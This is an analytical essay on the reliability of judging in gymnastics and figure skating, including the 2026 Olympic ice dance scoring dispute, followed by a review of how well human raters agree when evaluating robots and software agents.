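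The technical score is also a poor measure of difficulty, because it includes the grades of execution. A skater who lands an easy jump beautifully gets a higher technical score than one who lands the same jump badly. Under the ISU system, the same judges give these grades and the component marks, so a general impression of a skater can affect both. That impression might be reputation bias or a correct view that the skater is good, and neither has to involve difficulty.

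Cheng and Gonzalez recommend that separate officials give the two scores. This would stop one judge's opinion from entering both, but experience in gymnastics suggests the scores would still be correlated, because the new officials would still see the jumps.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would randomly assign judges to two groups and show both the same video, telling one group that the routine's difficulty is 5.6 and the other that it is 6.4. If the group told 6.4 gave a higher average execution mark, the difference would have to come from the stated difficulty. The same method would test whether raters are too easily pleased by impressive-looking AI behaviour.

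Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Rotthoff describes a different ideal experiment, in which researchers randomly assign difficulty levels to athletes, but says this is impossible in a competition where gymnasts choose their own routines. Cheng and Gonzalez suggest that future studies hold one of the two skating scores constant and examine how judges assign the other. Findlay's experiment with known and unknown skaters used the most similar method, but it varied what judges knew about the skater.

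Trained judges would be hard to deceive about the difficulty of familiar elements. An experimenter can't persuade them that a simple handstand is worth more than a double somersault. Skating may avoid this problem, because a technical panel assigns difficulty levels to elements such as spins, and judges see only the element's code, not its level. The International Skating Union (ISU) could show the levels to half of a trial panel and compare their grades with those of the other half.

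Physical measurements would also help. McGee describes research in which diving judges' marks closely matched measurements from video, including splash height and entry angle. Researchers could compare dives with nearly identical measurements and check whether the harder ones still scored higher. The measurements wouldn't capture some visible faults, but the comparison would no longer depend on the diver's average.

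FIG revises the value of elements after every Olympics, which might provide a natural experiment. If judges respond to official difficulty, execution marks for an element that gains value should rise relative to marks for similar elements that don't. Researchers would need to allow for changes in the deductions and in which gymnasts attempt the element.

### When a harder routine is worth the risk

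Suppose a gymnast has a safe routine with a difficulty of 5.6 and an expected execution score of 8.4, for a total of 14.0. She can replace one element with a harder one that adds 0.4 to her difficulty. Even if she stays on the apparatus, she will lose 0.2 on average in extra deductions for the new element. If she falls, she loses another 1.0.

With the new element, her total is 14.2 (6.0 + 8.2) without a fall and 13.2 with one. If the probability of a fall is *p*, her expected total is 14.2 − *p*, and the upgrade is worthwhile when *p* is below 20%. Suppose the execution judges are impressed by the harder element and give her 0.1 more than she deserves. Her expected total rises to 14.3 − *p*, and the upgrade is worthwhile when *p* is below 30%.

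| Risk of a fall | Safe routine | Harder routine, fair judges | Harder routine, bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.00 | 14.10 | 14.20 |
| 20% | 14.00 | 14.00 | 14.10 |
| 25% | 14.00 | 13.95 | 14.05 |
| 30% | 14.00 | 13.90 | 14.00 |
| 40% | 14.00 | 13.80 | 13.90 |

At a 25% risk, the bonus changes her best choice from the safe routine to the harder one. (If a fall also cost her the credit for the element, she could accept less risk in either case.)

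The bonus of 0.1 is hypothetical, but it is close to what the 2013 results allow. If bias explained the whole relationship among women, an extra 0.4 in difficulty on an average bars routine would add about 0.06 to the execution score, which would move the limit from 20% to 26%. The true bonus could be zero, or larger if extra faults are hiding part of it.

The scoring formula changes her decision more than the bonus does. Čuk and colleagues compared alternatives to the official formula, including one that counts execution twice and one that multiplies difficulty by execution. The table applies these formulas to the same gymnast.

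| Formula | Highest acceptable risk, fair judges | Highest acceptable risk, bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty + execution (official) | 20% | 30% |
| Difficulty + 2 × execution | 0% | 10% |
| Difficulty × execution | 36% | 46% |

If execution counts twice, the 0.2 in extra deductions cancels the gain in difficulty, and the gymnast shouldn't accept any risk of a fall. Multiplying difficulty by execution makes the harder routine more attractive. Organisers used a multiplied score at about 200 competitions in Canada in the 1990s, but Čuk and colleagues warn that it works only when difficulty scores are much lower than execution scores. Otherwise, gymnasts have an incentive to add difficulty at the expense of execution.

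The choice of formula can also decide medals. In one World Championship final on high bar, Zhang Chenglong won with 7.5 for difficulty and 8.666 for execution. Fabian Hambüchen had the best execution score of the three medallists, 8.866, but finished third because his difficulty score was only 7.1. If execution had counted twice, Hambüchen would have tied with Zhang, and if it had counted three times, he would have beaten both other medallists.

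Čuk and colleagues recalculated the men's results from the 2011 European Championships with more weight on execution. Doubling the weight would have changed 9 of the 72 qualifying places for the all-around and apparatus finals, and quadrupling it would have changed 20. The real effect would probably be larger, because these gymnasts had prepared their routines for the official formula and would have trained differently under another.

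After FIG removed the ceiling on difficulty, gymnasts responded with harder routines. On men's pommel horse, the median difficulty score in the European final rose from 5.7 in 2006 to 6.4 in 2011. Leskošek and colleagues compared scores from those two years on six apparatus, in both qualification and finals. Execution scores were lower in 2011 in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while difficulty scores were lower in only two. Harder routines probably caused some of the decline in execution scores. The deduction for a fall, which rose from 0.8 to 1.0 in 2009, also contributed, and judges may have become harsher in general.

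Under the Code of Points, gymnasts were never to increase difficulty at the expense of execution, but Čuk and colleagues observed that gymnasts and coaches often did so. In the example above, a gymnast with a 10% risk of falling would lose a tenth of a point on average by following that instruction.

Figure skating officials have tried to limit the incentive by restricting what skaters may attempt. Nathan Chen earned 79% of his free skate's technical score from seven jump elements when he won the 2019 world title, according to Cheng and Gonzalez. From the 2026–27 season, singles skaters may include only six jump elements, as Golden Skate's *ISU Congress 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports, and one of their three spins must be choreographic. Officials have also discussed for years whether skaters should perform more distinct technical and artistic programmes, according to Anything GOE's *Athletes and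 Coaches Want a Say on Big Changes from the ISU*. Golden Skate reports that the federation plans no major rule changes before 2030.

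## Does a panel correct its members' errors?

A panel corrects errors that differ from judge to judge, because one judge's generosity offsets another's harshness, but adding judges doesn't correct errors they all share. Most judged sports also drop the highest and lowest marks, which limits the influence of a single biased judge. One judge can still change a close result, as the ice dance final at the 2026 Winter Olympics showed.

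### What averaging removes

Suppose each judge's errors have variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. If *r* is above zero, then when one judge is too generous to a routine, the others tend to be too generous as well. The correlation between judges' marks is a different quantity, and it is usually high because the judges see the same good and bad routines.

Adding up the errors of *k* judges gives a total whose variance has two parts: *k* terms of *s*², one for each judge, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rs*², two for each pair of judges. Averaging divides the total by *k*, and therefore its variance by *k*²:

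$$\frac{ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows. The table shows the result for a typical judging error of 0.20 points.

| Judges | Error variance, *r* = 0 | Typical panel error | Error variance, *r* = 0.3 | Typical panel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 *s*² | 0.20 | 1.00 *s*² | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 *s*² | 0.09 | 0.44 *s*² | 0.13 |
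| 9 | 0.11 *s*² | 0.07 | 0.38 *s*² | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.30 *s*² | 0.11 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, nine judges are less accurate than three independent ones. Going from five judges to nine barely helps, and no panel of any size can get its typical error below 0.11.

Researchers usually predict the reliability of a panel from that of one judge with the Spearman-Brown formula:

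$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}_1}$$

The ICC for a single judge was 0.30 in the women's vault final in Belgrade, so the formula implies that a panel would need 21 judges to reach 0.90.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that errors are independent, and it can be badly wrong when they are not. In the rings example, the variance between gymnasts was 0.068 and the variance of one judge's errors was 0.040. If *r* is 0.3, then 0.012 of the error variance is shared. An analyst who has only the marks can't tell shared error from real differences between gymnasts, so the ICC for one judge appears to be 0.080 / 0.108, or 0.74. The formula then predicts 0.93 for a panel of five, but the share of variance in the panel's average that comes from real differences is 0.068 / 0.0856, or 0.79.

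Panel ICCs above 0.9, which are common in gymnastics, have the same problem. They show that the judges' separate errors largely cancelled out, but not how much error the judges shared. Estimating *r* requires a control score from outside the panel.

### How far one judge can move a trimmed mean

Suppose nine honest judges score a routine at 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and so on up to 8.8. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves seven marks that average 8.40. Now suppose the judge who would have given 8.4 wants this gymnast to win and gives a higher mark instead.

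| Mark the dishonest judge gives | Average of all nine | Average after dropping highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 (honest) | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| 8.6 | 8.42 | 8.43 |
| 8.8 | 8.44 | 8.46 |
| 10.0 | 8.58 | 8.46 |

Trimming works well against the extreme mark of 10.0, which would otherwise have added 0.18. But it makes the panel slightly more vulnerable to moderate exaggeration, because each mark that counts is now one of seven instead of one of nine. A dishonest judge does best by matching the highest mark from any colleague, and gains nothing by going higher.

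The judge can also mark down a rival in the same way. If the rival deserves the same 8.40, a mark of 8.0 lowers the rival's score to 8.34. Two gymnasts who deserved equal scores are now 0.11 apart, although the judge never gave a mark outside the range of the other eight. In figure skating, where a judge gives many separate marks for each performance, small exaggerations can add up.

### Ice dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics

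Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points to win the Olympic ice dance title in Milan. The news agency AP reported that the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans in the free dance, the longer of the competition's two segments, and that the Americans would have won without her marks.

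This can be checked against the official result sheets. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists every judge's marks for the free dance, and an ISU sheet of the same name lists them for the rhythm dance. When each judge's grades are converted into points, Dabouis's marks total about 137.5 for the French and 129.7 for the Americans, a margin of 7.7.

Her colleagues also disagreed widely. Three preferred the French, by 4.3, 3.3 and 1.0 points. Five preferred the Americans, by 4.1, 3.7, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.02. Excluding Dabouis and the judge who most favoured the Americans, the remaining seven judges preferred the French by 0.4 points on average.

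The judges disagreed most visibly about the French couple's twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns on one foot. The Daily Herald described a glaring mistake by Cizeron during them. On a scale from −5 to +5, one judge gave the twizzles 0 and two gave them 4. Dabouis gave them 3, the same grade she gave the Americans' twizzles.

To test AP's claim, we can remove her marks, drop the highest and lowest of the remaining eight for each element and component, and average the other six.

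| Marks counted | Rhythm dance | Free dance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges (official) | French by 0.46 | French by 0.97 | French by 1.43 |
| Without Dabouis in the free dance | French by 0.46 | Americans by 0.09 | French by 0.37 |
| Without Dabouis in either dance | Americans by 0.44 | Americans by 0.09 | Americans by 0.53 |

The claim is therefore correct only if her marks are removed from both dances. Removing them from the free dance alone, which had the margin that caused the controversy, would not have changed the medals. In the rhythm dance, she gave the French 93.34, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Only the fifth judge's marks on that dance's sheet add up to 93.34, so those marks must be hers. She gave the Americans about 87.6.

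The rules disregard the highest and lowest of the nine judges' marks for each element and component separately, not the highest and lowest totals. *Less human, more AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to report that this rule excluded Dabouis's score for the Americans in the free dance. Only one of her 12 marks for the Americans was the sole lowest, and none of her marks for the French was the sole highest. At least one colleague gave the same mark as she did in 23 of 24 cases. Removing her marks raises the Americans' free dance score by 0.76 and lowers the French score by only 0.30.

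The marks can't show why she scored as she did, because a sincere preference for one couple's style would produce the same pattern as favouritism. She was not the only judge with a clear preference. AP adds some evidence from the Grand Prix Final two months earlier, where she placed the Americans only narrowly ahead in the free dance even though the French had two deductions and a bad fall.

The ISU said it had "full confidence in the scores given". It argued that some variation within a panel is normal and that the scoring system has ways to reduce its effect. Both points are reasonable in general, but trimming did not remove this judge's influence.

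Even without her, this panel could not have separated the couples reliably. The other eight judges' margins in the free dance had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If nine judges vary that much and their errors are independent, their average margin has a standard error of 1.0 point, about as large as the official free dance lead. Another panel of equally good judges might easily have placed the Americans first.

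Combining the marks differently would also have changed the result of the free dance. Until 2002, as Zitzewitz explains, a skater won if five of nine judges ranked them first, even if the other four ranked them last. Under that rule, the Americans would have won the free dance and the French the rhythm dance, both by five judges to four. The size of one judge's preference would not have mattered, but the free dance would have depended on a judge who separated the couples by 0.02 points.

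Majority rule protects against a biased minority of judges but lets a majority decide the result. At the 2002 Salt Lake City Olympics, five judges, a bare majority of the panel, allegedly agreed in advance to place a Russian pair first.

### Why judges' errors become shared

Judges on one panel may share errors because they sit at a similar angle or were trained to look for the same faults. They may also influence each other, since some competitions let judges see their colleagues' marks after each performance, a practice called open feedback. Heiniger and Mercier report that Boen and colleagues found open feedback leads gymnastics judges to adapt their marks to those of the rest of the panel.

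Conformity makes a panel look more reliable whether or not its scores become more accurate. Suppose five judges privately think a routine deserves 7.8, 8.0, 8.1, 8.4 and 8.7, which average 8.2. If each moves halfway towards that average, the marks become 8.0, 8.1, 8.15, 8.3 and 8.45. The spread is half as large, but the average is still 8.2, so it is no more accurate than before.

The score becomes less accurate if the judges follow one colleague instead. Suppose the judge who favours 8.7 announces it first, and the others move halfway towards that mark. They now give 8.25, 8.35, 8.4 and 8.55, and the panel's average rises to 8.45. The first judge's opinion has 60% of the weight in that average instead of 20%. If the judges' private errors are independent, the variance of the panel's error doubles, from 0.20 *s*² to 0.40 *s*². An observer who saw only the final marks would think the judges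 agreed unusually well.

Judges might conform because they treat a colleague's mark as information. A judge who couldn't see a landing clearly might sensibly give some weight to what others saw. This can make that judge's own mark more accurate while making the panel's average less accurate, since the panel loses one independent opinion.

Judges might also conform to avoid looking incompetent or biased. Lee (2008) found that figure skating judges avoid giving marks that stand out from the rest of the panel's. Hiding the marks until everybody has entered theirs would prevent judges from copying each other, but it would not remove this motive. Experienced judges can often guess what their colleagues will give, especially to a famous skater, and a shared guess based on reputation would affect every mark.

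### Anonymous marks and hand-picked judges

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU stopped publishing which judge gave which mark. According to Zitzewitz, the ISU hoped this would protect judges from outside pressure and make vote trading harder, because a judge who had promised a vote could secretly break the promise. Opponents, including the American federation, objected that outsiders could no longer catch biased judges.

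Once marks were anonymous, Zitzewitz could no longer compare one judge with the rest of the panel, so he compared the scores of skaters who had a compatriot among the judges with those of skaters who did not. This compatriot-judge effect rose by about 20% after the marks became anonymous, but the increase was not statistically significant. It rose slightly again when skating adopted its current points system, even though that system gave judges' opinions less weight.

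These comparisons are between different periods, and anonymity wasn't the only thing that changed. For example, panels at major championships grew from 9 judges to 14 immediately after the scandal. The results therefore don't prove that anonymity made favouritism worse, but they give no sign that it helped. Skating has since abandoned anonymous judging, which is why the marks from Milan could be checked.

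When the ISU made judging anonymous, it also introduced a rule that a computer would ignore some judges' scores at random, for example 3 out of 12. The rule was meant to make collusion less certain to succeed. Under the averaging formula, cutting a panel from 12 independent judges to 9 raises its error variance by a third. Zitzewitz cites an analysis which found that the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs event at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if every judge's scores had counted.

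FIG, the governing body of gymnastics, tried giving more power to judges it considered especially good. A typical execution panel in Heiniger and Mercier's data had five ordinary judges and two reference judges, whom FIG selected and whose marks carried more weight. Heiniger and Mercier found that the reference judges were no more accurate than the others as a group, and they recommended that FIG stop giving them more power. If all seven judges are equally accurate and independent, giving two of them extra weight makes the panel's score less accurate.

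Who chooses the judges may matter more. Zitzewitz found in earlier work that national skating federations tended to send the judges with the largest records of national bias, while in ski jumping a central body chose those with the smallest. After 2002, the ISU discussed selecting skating judges itself but apparently did not do so. This comparison involves only two sports, but the difference makes sense because a national federation benefits from a judge who favours its athletes, while an international one does not.

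Excluding judges from the finalists' countries, as FIG does in apparatus finals, would be an even simpler protection against national bias, though it would not prevent vote trading.

### Monitoring judges without rewarding conformity

Both federations now use statistics to monitor their judges. FIG's programme calculates a marking score for each judge and flags marks that are unusually far from the control score. The ISU uses software to flag anomalous marks, and an Officials Assessment Commission then decides whether each one is a legitimate difference of opinion. Rejected marks or repeated errors can lead to sanctions. The ISU has also analysed more than 750,000 element marks and almost 270,000 component marks from 78 events to study consistency, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026).

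Monitoring of this kind can discourage honest marks. Suppose a judge believes a routine deserves 7.6 but expects a median of 8.2, because most colleagues probably missed faults that this judge saw. If the federation evaluates judges by their distance from the median, an honest 7.6 counts as an error of 0.6, while a dishonest 8.2 counts as no error. The safest strategy is to give the mark the judge expects from the others. If every judge does this, their errors become more correlated and the panel's score becomes less accurate, while the monitoring statistics improve.

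Checking marks one at a time may also miss a judge with a consistent preference. In Milan's free dance, 23 of the 24 marks Dabouis gave the top two couples matched at least one colleague's, so a search for isolated marks would have found at most one. The margin of 7.7 points appears only when the marks are added up, and it is still weak evidence about the judge because it comes from a single competition.

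Skating officials seem to recognise the risk of punishing a judge who is right. *ISU Congress 2026*, a set of notes on the skating federation's congress posted at Golden Skate, describes a Judge Evaluation Platform planned for the 2026–27 season. The platform is meant mainly to bring in experts' opinions, because the outlier on a panel is sometimes correct. This should help if the experts don't know the panel's marks when they review a performance. Otherwise, they may just repeat the panel's opinion.

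According to the same notes, about 15 to 20 of the 51 Olympic judges showed significant bias towards their own country. If the analysts used the usual 5% threshold, only two or three of 51 unbiased judges would be flagged by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The notes are a short account of a presentation and don't include the size of the biases.

In July 2026, the ISU appointed Emilie Billow as its first Head of Officials for figure skating, to oversee the education, evaluation and performance of judges and other officials. *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency* (Kellar, October 2026) describes her approach to training, accountability and technology. It is too early to know whether the new role has made judging more accurate.

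Some people in skating also want to let athletes contest marks during a competition. Broken Ice's *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* quotes the ISU's reply that debate over decisions is "a natural part of sport" and that skaters' views matter when the ISU revises its procedures.

Such inquiries would be most useful for decisions that a replay can settle, such as whether a skater completed the rotation of a jump. Gymnastics already makes this distinction by allowing inquiries about difficulty but not execution. Inquiries would do little about a judge who prefers one couple's style. They could also introduce a new bias, because athletes contest marks that are too low but rarely those that are too high. Skaters whose teams know when to object would benefit most.

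### Computer-assisted judging

Computers could provide an assessment that doesn't depend on nationality or on the other judges' opinions. In skating, the ISU has tested a system that uses six cameras around the rink to measure the rotation, height and length of jumps and the positions in spins. According to Reuters, the first aim is to help the technical panel decide, for example, whether a jump was fully rotated. Scoring by computer might come later.

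In February 2026, the ISU had not set a date for official use. Its director general, Colin Smith, said the tools needed to be "accurate and foolproof". The ISU then announced in *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) that judges would have the system as a support tool the following season, and that it might gradually become part of the formal scoring.

Paolo Pizzocari, a former international judge, told Reuters that errors often arise because the rules are too complex for people to process, with dozens of criteria to assess within seconds. If he is right, measuring rotations and edges automatically might also improve the marks that judges still give, because they could pay more attention to the rest of the performance. This is plausible, but it needs a test in which judges mark the same programmes with and without the measurements.

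Fujitsu has developed a gymnastics judging system with the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG). Researchers who studied AI-assisted judging in the sport write on AIhub that the technology is attractive because speed and the limits of human perception cause many judging errors. They add that whether algorithms are more accurate than people is not the only issue.

Neither federation seems to have published a measured error rate to compare with that of human judges. An overall rate would also reveal little about accuracy on hard decisions, because most decisions are easy. Suppose 4 jumps in every 100 are borderline, and a system gets all the others right but only 2 of these 4. It would be correct 98% of the time but no better than a coin toss on the borderline jumps, where officials need it. A useful test would report accuracy on those jumps separately, checked against a slow video review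 by people who had not seen the system's answer.

A computer's mistakes could also be harder to correct than a judge's. If the cameras misread a jump and all nine judges trust the result, all nine make the same error. The correlation *r* for that decision is then close to 1, so averaging their marks doesn't reduce the error. Judges could limit this problem by entering their marks before seeing the measurements, with a disagreement between the two triggering a review.

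## How well do people agree when they judge robots and software agents?

People agree closely about whether a robot completed a task, and fairly closely about how well it did so or which of two attempts was better. They agree much less when the deciding detail is too small to see. Most of the studies mixed successful attempts with obvious failures, which makes agreement easier. There is less evidence about how well people compare two competent attempts, and such comparisons become more common as robots improve.

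### Was the task done?

The simplest question for a rater is whether the attempt succeeded. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such labels for 6,500 attempts by a simulated household robot at 65 short actions, such as placing a mug under a coffee dispenser or closing a blender lid. The annotators saw the instruction, the initial scene and images of the final scene from several cameras. They labelled 3,762 attempts as successes and 2,738 as failures. A second annotator independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen attempts and agreed with the first label on 95.4% of them.

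Two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators each called 57.9% of the attempts successes at random, they would agree on about 51% of them (0.579² + 0.421²). The observed agreement of 95.4% gives a kappa of about 0.91.

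Agreement is lower for software agents that operate a phone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, recruited nine graduate students to label 931 trajectories from four agents using 59 apps. Between two and four students independently labelled each trajectory. They could play a video of it, inspect the screenshot and action at every step, and read the agent's reasoning. On average, two students agreed 88.4% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. In the final labels, 52.8% of trajectories were successes, so kappa is about 0.77.

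Both collections have a similar balance of successes and failures, so that can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a household robot's result is usually visible at the end, while success on a phone may depend on something the agent did many screens earlier. Instructions can also be ambiguous. If someone asks an agent to set an alarm for seven and it also deletes the alarm for eight, careful raters might disagree about whether it succeeded.

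These figures give a rough estimate of how often one rater is right. Suppose two raters each have accuracy *a* and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of the attempts. The 95.4% agreement for the household robot then implies an accuracy of 97.6%, or about one wrong label in 42. The 88.4% agreement for the phone agents implies 93.8%, or about one in 16. The true error rates are higher if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

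When the students disagreed about a trajectory, they discussed it and agreed on a final label. The discussion probably corrected many oversights, such as a screenshot that one of them had missed. It could also have let a confident student persuade a colleague who was right, and it did not correct mistakes they had all made.

### How well was it done?

Two robots can both put a cup on a plate, one smoothly and the other after dropping it twice. To capture such differences, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, had ten experts score videos of real robots from 1 to 10. The experts considered whether the robot completed the task, how smoothly it moved, whether it visibly hit or dropped anything, and how long it took. The collection contains more than 6,000 attempts at over 50 tasks, some by trained robots and some by robots a person controlled remotely.

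The ICC was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. Liu and colleagues also compared each expert's scores with those of the other nine. The rank correlation averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across experts, so some agreed with the group noticeably less than others did.

There is also some evidence that the scores are valid. Liu and colleagues calculated a score for each attempt from the task outcome, the execution time, visible collisions and how smoothly the joints moved. With weights chosen by hand, this score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' average. After the researchers adjusted the weights to match experts' rankings of other attempts, the correlation rose to 0.90. The experts were therefore responding largely to things that can be recorded. However, the formula relies on the same criteria the experts were told to use, so it can't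 show whether those criteria are the right ones.

In *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight raters used a scale from 1 to 5 to score 800 videos of a simulated robot arm doing ten tasks. The arm succeeded in 63% of the videos. The ICC for the eight-rater average, calculated separately for each task, had a mean of 0.951. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.71 for one rater.

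The same study reports a correlation of 0.82 between single raters, which measures something different from the ICC of 0.71. This version of the ICC treats it as error when one rater is consistently harsher than another, and it covers only differences within a task. Pooling all the tasks can raise agreement simply because robots do some tasks better than others.

Gymnastics studies also report ICCs, so their results can be compared with the robot figures. A single judge's ICC at the men's University Games in Belgrade ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, depending on the session and apparatus, and both robot figures are within that range. This doesn't mean that the robot raters were as accurate as gymnastics judges, because more than a third of the robot attempts were failures, and it is much easier to tell a robot that drops the cup from one that delivers it than to decide which of two clean vaults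 was better.

### How much agreement is left among successes?

Obvious failures inflate agreement, just as the ICC is higher for gymnasts of mixed ability than for finalists. Liu and colleagues' experts may also have agreed more easily because they were told whether each attempt had succeeded. They couldn't disagree about the outcome, and they had to consider task completion first when a case was ambiguous.

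A rough calculation suggests that the outcome accounts for only a small part of the experts' agreement. Success or failure alone had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' average score, so it explains about 28% of the variance in the ranking (0.53² = 0.28). With an ICC of 0.88, real differences make up 88% of the variance in one expert's scores and error makes up 12%. Removing the 28% due to the outcome reduces the real differences from 0.88 to 0.63 of the original variance (0.88 × 0.72). The ICC would then be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12), or 0.84.

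This estimate treats the variance of ranks as the variance of scores and assumes that experts make errors of the same size on successes and failures. It also averages over successes and failures, so agreement on successes alone could be lower. Liu and colleagues deliberately included successes with retries, jerky movement and collisions. If most successes had been clean, there would have been fewer differences in quality for the experts to agree on.

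Xue and colleagues' data allow a more direct check, because the robot succeeded in all 66 videos of one task. The ICCs for the ten tasks average 0.951, so they add up to 9.51. The other nine can total at most 9, so the ICC for this task must be at least 0.51. If the other nine averaged 0.97, this task's ICC would be 0.78.

| ICC for the other nine tasks | All-success task, average of eight raters | All-success task, one rater |
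|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the maximum) | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.951 (all tasks equal) | 0.951 | 0.71 |

Eight raters together could therefore distinguish better successes from worse ones at least moderately well. A single rater might have been nearly as reliable as on the other tasks, or barely better than chance. The middle row is close to the 0.30 for a single judge in the women's vault final at Belgrade, where the gymnasts were also very similar, but nothing in the data makes that row more likely than the others.

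Xue and colleagues' automatic scorer shows a similar drop. Its within-task correlation with the raters' average was 0.79 for all videos and 0.59 for successes alone. Less reliable human ratings and a narrower range of quality among the successes may each explain part of the drop.

### Which attempt was better?

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected the kind of judgement that developers use to train reward models. Three annotators watched pairs of videos in which two robots attempted the same task, and chose the one with the higher execution quality. They didn't know which robot was which, and they couldn't call a tie. The four criteria in their instructions were smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force.

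The researchers repeated this in two simulated settings with 200 pairs each. One was LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, and the other reproduced a real two-armed robot and its workspace. All three annotators made the same choice for 78.5% of the pairs in LIBERO and 80.0% in the other setting, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

If each annotator picks the better video with probability *p*, independently of the other two, then

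$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

Unanimity of 78.5% implies that *p* is 92%, and 80.0% implies 93%. These estimates are probably too high. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but some pairs are obvious and others are nearly tied. It also assumes that annotators never make the same mistake for the same reason. The table shows three situations that would each produce the 78.5% observed in LIBERO.

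| Situation | One annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs are equally hard and errors are independent | 92% |
| Annotators are always right on 71% of pairs and guess on the other 29% | 86% |
| On 10% of pairs something misleads all three, and the first situation applies to the rest | 82% |

In the third situation, the camera might hide a collision from all three annotators, so that they all prefer the wrong robot. Their agreement would then count as evidence of accuracy. The shared instructions could have a similar effect. They make annotators more consistent by specifying what to look for, but if they give smoothness too much weight, every annotator will too.

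All these estimates also assume that one video is better than the other. If the two are equally good, or one is smoother while the other is gentler with the object, a split vote may describe the pair most accurately.

The rate of agreement also depends on the mix of successes and failures. Of the 200 pairs in each setting, 67 contained a success and a failure, 66 contained two successes and 67 contained two failures. If the annotators were unanimous on all the mixed pairs, which seems plausible because task completion was one of the criteria, then they were unanimous on only 90 of the other 133 pairs in LIBERO (68%) and 93 of 133 in the second setting (70%). For those 133 pairs in LIBERO, the first situation in the table would imply an accuracy of 88%, and a mixture of certainty and guessing would imply 78%.

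Some pairs of failures were probably easy to judge too. In the second setting, three of the six robot models succeeded on more than half of their attempts and the other three on less than 8%. Wang, Ruan and colleagues describe a pair of failures in which one robot reached into a box and tried to grasp the block, while the other trembled in place. Few people would hesitate over which was better. A developer comparing two versions of one good model would have fewer pairs like this.

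Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether they disagree because of lapses of attention or differences in taste. The unanimity figures imply that any two of the three annotators agreed on about 86% of pairs. If every disagreement came from a lapse, an annotator rejudging the same pairs a week later would repeat only about 86% of the choices. But if the annotators had firm but different opinions about, say, speed and gentleness, each would repeat almost every choice.

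Whether annotators disagree because of lapses or because of differing tastes affects how to collect labels. Asking the same annotator again would reduce the effect of lapses, but an annotator with a firm opinion would give the same label again. Adding annotators would reduce the effect of both lapses and individual tastes, but where tastes differ, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the robot should satisfy.

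### Details that raters can't see

Agreement was much worse in a study where the right answer depended on tiny gaps. In *RIFT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six coding agents to write a working simulation of a room from a photograph, with doors and drawers that a simulated robot could open. Five raters then compared the simulations for ten photographs, in 150 pairs. Two of them judged each pair and could call a tie.

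The raters agreed on which room was the better reconstruction for 104 of the 150 pairs (69.3%), but on which was readier for a robot to use for only 72 (48.0%). They also called more ties on the second question, 41% of votes compared with 24% on the first. A reward model like the one Yang and colleagues describe would learn nothing from those ties.

With three possible answers, chance agreement is about 35% on the first question and 34% on the second. The table shows these results on the same scale as those from the other studies that asked for a choice.

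| Study and question | Agreement between two raters | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues: did the robot succeed? | 95.4% | 51% | 0.91 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues: did the phone agent succeed? | 88.4% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Wang, Ruan and colleagues: which robot did better? | about 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Wu and colleagues: which room is the better reconstruction? | 69.3% | 35% | 0.53 |
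| Wu and colleagues: which room is readier for a robot? | 48.0% | 34% | 0.21 |

Kappas from different studies are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the mix of cases and on whether raters can call a tie. But the same raters judged the same pairs on both questions about rooms, and the difference in kappa is large. Kappas for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 on the first question and from −0.15 to 0.38 on the second, where three pairs of raters agreed less often than chance would predict. If the work was divided evenly, each pair of raters shared only 15 comparisons, so the extreme values may be partly luck.

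Wu and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the limits of the images. A cabinet door can look perfect when closed but jam when a robot pulls it, because it overlaps its frame by a few millimetres. A handle can look normal but be too thin to grip. Raters saw the room from several angles, with the doors open and closed, but gaps of less than a centimetre are hard to see in such images. The wording may also have contributed, since "readiness" could mean that one drawer opens reliably or that most of them open somehow. Raters who understood it differently would disagree even if they could see every defect.

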